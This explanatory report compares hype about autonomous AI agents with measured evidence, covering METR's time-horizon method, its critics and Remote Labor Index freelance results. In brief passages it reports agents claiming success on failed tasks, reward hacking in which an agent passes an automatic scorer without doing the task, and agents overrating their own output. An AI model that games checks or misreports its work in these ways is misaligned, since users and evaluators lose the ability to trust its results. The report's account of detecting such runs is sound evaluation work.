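# Hype about autonomous AI agents and the measured evidence of what they can do

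## What do people mean by an autonomous agent, and what counts as hype?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a program for executing code, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. When the model runs as a chatbot, it writes one reply and waits for the person to write again. An agent's model can also reply with a command, which the software carries out before returning the result to the model, which then replies again. Companies sell agents that write software, search the web, fill in forms and handle customers' questions.

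People disagree widely about what AI agents can do alone. Some company leaders, investors and journalists describe them as digital workers on the way to general intelligence, while some critics describe the same products as chatbots with extra buttons. Many tests of agents now exist, and their results can show where either group is wrong. But comparing beliefs with test results requires some agreement on what "agent", "autonomous" and "general intelligence" mean, and people dispute all three terms.

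"Agent" has no standard definition, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasises the result. Anthropic's definition requires the model to control its own process and use of tools. A script that calls a language model at five set points and delivers a finished invoice arguably meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, because a programmer fixed the order of the steps in advance. Lassiter and Bent prefer to treat being an agent as a matter of degree, along dimensions that include autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and the ability to adapt. They also describe a user study in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how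 far it would act on them.

### One run through the loop

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses one example request throughout, which can also illustrate the loop. The goal is to help a user understand what generative AI has done to the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The software around the model, which engineers call the scaffold, puts the request in the model's input along with a list of tools for browsing the web, controlling a graphical interface, running code and writing documents.

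The model first outputs a plan: read the literature, choose some narrower questions, find data, analyse them and write a report. It then outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a web search for studies of productivity. The model can only produce text, so the scaffold reads the tool call, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then generates the next step, which might be to open one of the studies or, if a paywall blocks it, to look for another. The cycle may repeat hundreds of times as the agent downloads government data, runs code that fails, receives error messages and corrects the code. It stops when the model signals that the task is complete, when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or money, or when the user intervenes.

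In this arrangement, a wrong figure copied at step four is still in the input at step forty, so small errors can compound when nobody is checking. The signal that a task is complete is also model output, so an agent can report success on a task it has failed.

### Autonomy and capability

A person may take part in the loop often or rarely. Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how much its developers intend it to operate without user involvement. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, which is what the system can accomplish under stated conditions. They name their five levels of autonomy after the role left to the user.

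At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for a search query or a line of code. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent might summarise reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 the agent plans and works over long stretches, and the user is a *consultant*, who supplies preferences and expert judgement but may be unable to take control directly. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it needs a password, cannot get past an obstacle or needs consent for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can only read a log of what the agent has done or press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, at level 2.

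An agent can have a lot of autonomy and little capability, or the reverse. A model with excellent test scores has little autonomy if its developer requires it to consult the user before every action. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do almost nothing, but it is highly autonomous if it runs thousands of sums in the background unsupervised. A product advertised as "fully autonomous" could therefore have any success rate.

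The separation is less clean than the definition suggests, though. Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation", in which the evaluator picks a threshold of success and runs the agent with no help. If the agent passes, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a helper gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on assistance until it reaches the threshold, and the amount of help it needed sets its level. A poor agent built to run unattended would therefore receive a low level, because it fails without help. So the essay describes two different quantities, the involvement a design allows for and the involvement the agent needs to succeed. Most public argument about autonomous agents is about how much help they need, while most product descriptions report what the design allows for.

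### Why "general intelligence" yields different verdicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Whether it exists depends on how one defines "matches", "people" and "most". *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on "levels of AGI" by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), compared nine existing definitions. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work of economic value. The computer scientist Shane Legg, who co-wrote the paper, had described a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a set of trials that included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which requires a robot body. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models of mid-2023 were already AGIs because they could discuss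 and attempt such a wide range of things.

Morris and colleagues classified AI systems by generality and performance. A system is either narrow or general, and its performance is measured against adults who have the skill in question: "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "Competent" at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A general system earns a rating only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. They rated the chatbots of September 2023 "Emerging AGI". People who agreed on every test result could still disagree about whether those chatbots were AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought they already were, while OpenAI's charter set a bar that Morris and colleagues matched to "Virtuoso", three levels higher.

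The grid did not settle what counts as AGI, because it deliberately left open the list of tasks and the share of them that a system must pass. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Marcus, tries to supply both. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test scores. Ten broad abilities count for 10 points each, and physical skills are excluded.

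| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

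The total depends heavily on how the abilities are combined. Averaging only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would give GPT-5 97%. Judging it by its weakest ability would give 0%, because it could not retain new information from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is only one option. They recommend publishing the score for each ability, since a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. The scores date from October 2025, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.

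Agents raise a further difficulty with this method, because an agent is a model together with its scaffold. Developers work around the model's missing memory by giving it very long inputs or a searchable store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. That criticism is fair for the model, but a customer whose agent keeps adequate notes in a file may not care where the memory is stored. How far the notes can substitute for learning over weeks of work is an empirical question that the score does not address.

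The score also does not cover autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of AGI definition, points out that psychometric definitions omit autonomous agency and do not state whether performance under prompting is enough. It adds that nobody has established whether a test item built for humans measures the same property in a machine. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) criticizes existing efforts for missing part of the breadth of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Morris and colleagues gave autonomy a separate scale, on which rising capability "unlocks" each further step, and they expected full autonomy to need a Virtuoso system or better. Feng and colleagues disagree, arguing that an agent with modest capabilities can run unattended if the task is simple and well scoped.

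Some people in the industry no longer define AGI in cognitive terms. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit for AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. He may well be right, but this view makes a claim to have reached AGI very hard to refute unless the speaker names a definition.

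### Hype as a gap with a date

In this report, hype is a public claim or expectation of performance that exceeds what the best evidence available at the time supports. A claim or expectation below that level is an underestimate.

In an invented example, a vendor announces in March that its agent resolves 80% of customer requests without help, while the best available test shows 50%, a gap of +30 points. A critic writes in the same month that such agents resolve 10%, a gap of −40 points. By December a new model resolves 85%. The vendor's March claim was still hype, because no evidence supported it at the time. If the critic repeats the 10% figure in December, it is 75 points too low.

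Well-founded doubts also go out of date, some faster than others. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated leading language models as only "Emerging" at mathematics and at tasks involving factual accuracy. Two years later, GPT-5 got full marks on the mathematics questions, which range from arithmetic to calculus, in a test battery assembled by Hendrycks and colleagues. By then, the 2023 rating for mathematics underestimated the technology. The doubt about factual accuracy still held, since GPT-5 scored 0 of the 4 points for avoiding fabricated answers, the same as GPT-4.

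The gap between a claim and a test result can be measured only when both concern the same task under the same conditions, and often they do not. Forecasts are harder to assess, because when they are made they can be compared only with a trend and an argument. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes the extreme case, which it calls deep hype: promises of civilisational change at so vague and distant a date that nobody can check them now, so no gap can be measured. The essay is openly hostile to the industry and relies on statements by its leaders, so it is better evidence of how such promises function than of what the systems can do. It also treats hype as deliberate persuasion, whereas defining hype as a gap leaves out motive, because a speaker's sincerity does not determine whether a claim is accurate.

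The sociology of expectations studies why people make promises about technology and what those promises do before anyone knows whether they will come true. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) proposed studying how people use the future in the present to marshal resources and coordinate work, instead of trying to predict it. Their main case was the transplanting of animal organs into humans, a field where expectations had swung between revolution and despair. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) developed this research further in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, an editorial for a journal issue. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), they argue that a promise draws investment, talent and legitimacy, which make its fulfilment more likely.

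Promises that attract funding do not always come true. Brown and Michael observe that the past is "littered with failed futures", often despite their having been funded. Promises have the most influence while a technology is young. According to *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015), an emerging technology is defined partly by having its main impact still ahead and its uses still fluid, so there is little evidence to test a promise against. If a bold claim about agents helps to fund the research that later makes it true, the later success does not show that the claim was well founded. Brown and Michael also report that people commonly revise old expectations to fit how things turned out, which is a strong reason to keep a claim's original wording, with its date and the name of the model.

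### From AutoGPT to late 2026

The agents that people argue about are recent. In March 2023 an open-source program called AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop, so that a user could type a goal and the program would generate its own sub-tasks. It spread fast among developers, many of whom saw it repeat itself without making progress. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues still listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked".

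In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it marketed as an AI software engineer. The industry then declared 2025 the "year of agents". OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, the same month Altman predicted that agents might join the workforce that year. By June, Feng and colleagues were describing excitement about autonomous agents as pervasive and citing other researchers who argued that nobody should build fully autonomous ones. In late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

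## How is an agent's capability measured, and what does a time horizon mean?

Statements such as "agents can finish a day's work" usually rest on measurements by METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an agent's capability by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent is expected to complete successfully half the time. Since March 2025, METR has plotted these horizons against the models' release dates, and the graph has become widely known. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the New York Times compared it to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They add that the graph helped to start a campaign for slowing AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator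 Bernie Sanders.

### The parts of an agent test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark for a chatbot can be little more than a set of exam questions. A benchmark for an agent must also provide a computing environment, tools and a limit on how long the agent may run. People have to attempt the same tasks if the score is to be interpreted in human terms.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the January 2026 version of its task set, which has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Short tasks, such as looking up a fact, take a person seconds or minutes. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a long one, writing custom CUDA kernels (code that runs on a graphics chip) for trade executions without losing any functionality, which takes a human programmer about eight hours. Each task is self-contained, with written instructions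 that someone new to the project could follow.

The choice of scaffold affects the score. METR first tries a new model on a small development set, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Evaluators call this elicitation. When METR moved its tests from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, it ran several models on the same tasks on both platforms. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect, and a statistical test on its task scores indicated that the drop was not just chance. METR attributes the drop to the Vivaria scaffold bringing out slightly stronger performance. The difference was small for most of the models.

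Each run also has a limit on time and on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An agent that runs out of tokens before finishing a task fails it, however capable the model is, so METR checks afterwards whether the limit was high enough.

The human baseline comes from contractors. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

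Finally, a program scores the result, for instance by running the agent's code. Automatic scoring is inexpensive and consistent, but an agent can sometimes satisfy the program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Tasks can also be flawed. For the January 2026 version, METR removed 15 tasks and altered 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring code had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

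### From timed experts to a horizon

METR's calculation starts with how long people take to complete each task. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average does. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours and an ordinary average of two and a half. A typical task has about four attempts. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead.

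METR then runs the agent six times on each task and records every run as a success or a failure. Short tasks mostly produce successes and long ones mostly failures. To summarise the pattern, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer. In one convenient form the equation is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the ratio is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of k. METR writes the same curve as a straight line, in which the logarithm of the odds of success falls steadily with the logarithm of human time. That is why doubling the length of a task has the same effect on the odds anywhere along the curve.

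GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, can serve as a historical example. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, a figure that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, took from METR's report on the model. The equation has only two unknowns, so these two points fix the whole curve. At 25 minutes p is 0.8, which means that (25/137)^k must equal 0.25, and k works out at about 0.815. The rest follows:

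| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

On the fitted curve, GPT-5's predicted success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a reasonable chance on some tasks well beyond its horizon, but its predicted failure rate was already one in five on tasks that take a person only 25 minutes. The same curve gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for 99% reliability. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

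Even the 80% figure deserves some caution. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that a two-parameter curve cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If a new model improves only on very hard tasks, the fitted curve flattens and can cross the 80% line at a shorter task length. The published 80% horizon could then fall even though the model did no worse on any task.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. If each run succeeded independently with the probability the fitted curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of runs on a task would all succeed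 or all fail. The actual share was 83%. Rerunning an agent on a task it has failed therefore helps much less often than the 50% suggests.

METR also calculates a confidence interval for each estimate by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and runs and recalculating the horizon. For GPT-5, the estimate was 137 minutes, with a 95% interval of 68 to 281 minutes. When METR measured the model again on the larger task set of January 2026, the horizon was 214 minutes, 55% higher, with an interval of 117 to 480. If the slope stayed the same, that increase would raise the predicted success rate on an eight-hour task from 26% to 34%. The new estimate was within the original interval, but readers who remembered only the original estimate would have missed how uncertain it was.

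### What METR says the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a "two-hour" task in twenty minutes. An agent could also run all night on something trivial, which would show autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense but very little capability.

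METR also defines task length narrowly. It counts solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work. It uses "long task" to mean something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

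The humans in the comparison are new to the work. A contractor new to a code base needs longer than an employee who has maintained it for years, and METR thinks its task times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a new hire two hours, and a company's experienced staff could need much less time for the same tasks.

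METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can do all jobs, even though that is a full working day. Its tasks come mainly from three technical fields, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. In its original paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work they scored substantially lower when METR judged their results as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

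### How fast the horizon has grown

Three of METR's publications give different rates of growth, and all three rates are still in circulation.

| Publication | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | about 3-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | about 7-fold |
| November 2026 | recent frontier models | about 3.6 months | about 10-fold |

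Part of the smooth speed-up that the table seems to show comes from the choice of models and tasks. For the whole period since 2019, the January 2026 analysis gave a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. For models since 2023 alone, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. So roughly half of the drop from 196 to 131 days came from leaving out models from before 2023, and the other half from changing the tasks.

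New tasks can change the slope of the trend by lowering the measured horizons of old models and raising those of new ones. On the January set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, so the line became steeper without any new model. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, counts 155 tasks that appear in both sets, so the two are far from independent tests of the trend.

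By early 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks in METR's test, which made their time horizons hard to measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In mid-January Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. A few weeks later METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and the forecast looked much too conservative. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks and the model succeeded at most of the tasks it did have, and Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally.

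When the interval is that wide, the analyst's choices can also affect the estimate more. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, according to METR's note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). In May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. A month later it ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). It judged the results consistent with the existing trend, partly based on information from Anthropic.

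### The update of November 2026

METR responded to the shortage with a new set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports results for public models on abilities that matter for AI research.

The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, roughly 17 times GPT-5's original figure from fifteen months earlier.

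That is a very large change even if the figure of a week is wrong by a factor of two, which it could be. The weakest part of the measurement is how long people take to do the long tasks. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. Paying several professionals to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, so a test with longer tasks is likely to depend on estimates too.

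The new tests also include tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on these. One task was to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Another task was to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than humans.

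METR had seen signs of this divide earlier. In the June evaluation, Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to put first. METR (2026) tested a successor, Mythos 5.1, on a task called Sunlight, in which the agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report, and on a test of conceptual argument. It also used a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) thought the next model, Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its speedrun result and what Anthropic had told METR. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 before METR signed them off.

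The divide may stem from how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for attempts that succeed, so it works best where a program can check the answer at once, as in much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. The classic graph is based on automatically scored tasks, the kind on which this training works best. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for scepticism about AI forecasts, told MIT Technology Review that the more creative evaluations were a welcome change and that the models' weakness on open-ended work was unsurprising.

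### How much the estimates depend on the human times

Critics of the graph disagree about which part of it is unsound. One possible weakness is the human times, which METR's main analysis treats as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis on 29 November, treating the times as uncertain, and the confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14%. If all the human times were too long or too short by as much as one worker typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3.

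METR's method understates agents' time horizons in one respect. It estimates how long a task takes by averaging only the successful human attempts, but someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Counting failed attempts raises the estimated task lengths, and therefore the models' horizons, by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change only if the error varied with task length. ErnestScribbler identifies one way that could happen. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger workers, the times for those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. The published data are not enough to check this, so ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data that would be.

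Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians at Berkeley, question METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. They estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that it is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes 3. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold and look identical on the graph.

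Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted held-out results better than METR's on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era, and the new estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's published intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the correction changes little at the recent end of the graph, which is the part people argue about. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. They warn that the relationship may not be straight for tasks longer than those in the January set, so a week-long horizon may need a separate conversion.

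METR had already partly conceded this point in its January note, saying that a more flexible curve would be better. It had wanted a method people could easily understand, and had thought of the 80% horizon as something of a robustness check. METR later tried flexible curves, but they did no better than the simpler one. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate curve to each model, whereas their own curves all share a single shape.

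### Whether the trend reaches beyond the test

Another complaint is that the test measures the same skills that AI companies train their models in. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post of December 2025 by the user shash42, pointed out that only 14 tasks in the original set fell in the range that then separated the leading models. Most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, and OpenAI had said openly that it was training its coding models for such skills. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. shash42 argues that progress on these tasks is unlikely to generalise to work that companies have not trained for, but does not accuse anyone of training for the graph.

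In January 2026, Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, argued more broadly against the belief that the graph shows AI on course to replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR usually replies to such objections that it has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the absolute time horizons differ. In a comment on Transformer, Witkin answers that the benchmarks for those domains share the same faults: annotators guessed many of the task times, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and companies tune their models for all of these benchmarks. If he is right, the similarity between the trends is weaker confirmation than it appears.

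Witkin is right that several trends with a common source of error are not independent evidence. But this doesn't refute the improvement on the tasks themselves, and a skill is still real if an agent was trained for it. A company that wants an agent to write graphics-chip code benefits from one trained to do so. Progress on those tasks does not establish that agents can do jobs in general, and METR rejects that inference too.

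In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between test and workplace using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. He calculates that an extrapolation of METR's trend gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That would put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. However, METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. The figure is a reconstruction from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a separate score that combines many benchmarks, so an unknown part of the gap may come from the conversion. Agents' poor results on freelance projects are more direct evidence that horizons do not carry over unchanged to paid work.

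Projecting the trend forward adds another uncertainty. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to the January 2026 data. All four described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss considers METR's modelling good and its main story right, but also calls the 80% horizons "an order of magnitude off" in the post's title. METR defends the exponential on the grounds that it fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and that METR has seen no sign of growth slowing. This is a fair reason to describe the record with an exponential, but a much weaker reason to trust one for 2029.

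### Whether capability has a natural scale

The most general objection would apply even if every human time were exact. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the speed of AI progress need an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since the step from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius equals the step from 30 to 31. Lewis holds that AI capability has none. Every available measure records something related to capability but not identical to it, and one unit on the measure may represent more improvement at some points than at others.

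In discussing the graph, Understanding AI divides GPT-5's horizon of around three hours by GPT-2's two seconds and concludes that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" (its quotation marks). The ratio of the times is correct, but it doesn't establish that the tasks are 5,400 times harder or that the model is 5,400 times more capable, because nobody has shown that a doubling of human time always corresponds to the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian's results indicate that it does not between 2 and 30 minutes.

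Besides time horizons, the method in their paper gives each AI an ability score based on which tasks it solved, with no unit of time attached. When they rescaled these scores to fit the graph, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with a squared correlation of 0.996. This suggests that the graph ranks the models much as an ordinary statistical measure of ability would, but that it is doubtful whether each point can be read as a literal number of minutes.

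Lewis's objection is strongest against words like "exponential" and "accelerating" when they describe AI capability as such. There is good evidence, within wide intervals, that the length of software task that models complete half the time doubled in about four months. This does not show that AI became "twice as capable", because nobody has defined that quantity. METR keeps to the narrower kind of claim in its own explanation, where it calls the time horizon "a measure of the difficulty of a task". Some uses do not require a scale for intelligence. For example, a company choosing between two coding agents needs to know which is better and how often it fails at the work in question.

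## Do test scores carry over to real work?

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on jobs that clients have already paid people to do, which is a direct way to find out how often agents fail at paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, created the index. Agents have scored far lower on it than on most benchmarks, though their scores have risen quickly.

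### Freelance projects as a test

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. The 358 freelancers they recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the site and sold examples of past work for about $41 each. Every project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One brief is for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another is for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice-over.

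The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few were much larger, which raises the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, video, audio, data analysis and game development. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that require a team and jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, so an agent that completed all 240 projects could still be a poor substitute for a freelancer. But not all the exclusions favor the agents, because they also left out back-end software development, which is closer to what agents do well.

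Three trained evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned job. There is no partial credit. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

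The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, which is less informative than it sounds because almost every project failed. Two judges who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. More reassuringly, the researchers rechecked every piece of work that the evaluators had marked as a success, so the published rates are unlikely to contain many false successes.

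Outsiders can check only part of this, because the developers keep 230 of the projects private to prevent companies from training models on them. The research group Epoch AI marks the Remote Labor Index "Not enough info" in its directory of benchmarks.

### From 6 projects to 38

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. About 18% of the agents' submissions included corrupted files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality; some had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the brief specified eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple interactive charts. The projects Manus completed to a professional standard were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

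Newer models did much better, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects:

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

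An earlier figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, is also in circulation. It reflects 35 successes on the 218 projects for which the evaluators then had results. The final figure, 15.8%, covers all 240 projects.

Neither figure is very precise, because 240 projects are a small sample of the world's freelance work. A rate of 15.8% on 240 projects has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 20%. The rise since October 2025 is far too large to be chance, and Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 probably is too. Manus led the next two agents in the original ranking by only one project, which is small enough to be chance.

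Some of the improvement came from the software around the models. For the 2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety put each model in a scaffold that developers use every day, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's. It gave them a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor where the job needed one. A second agent reviewed the work and sent it back for revision, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. The spending cap was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 is therefore a better measure of progress in the models than comparing it with Manus.

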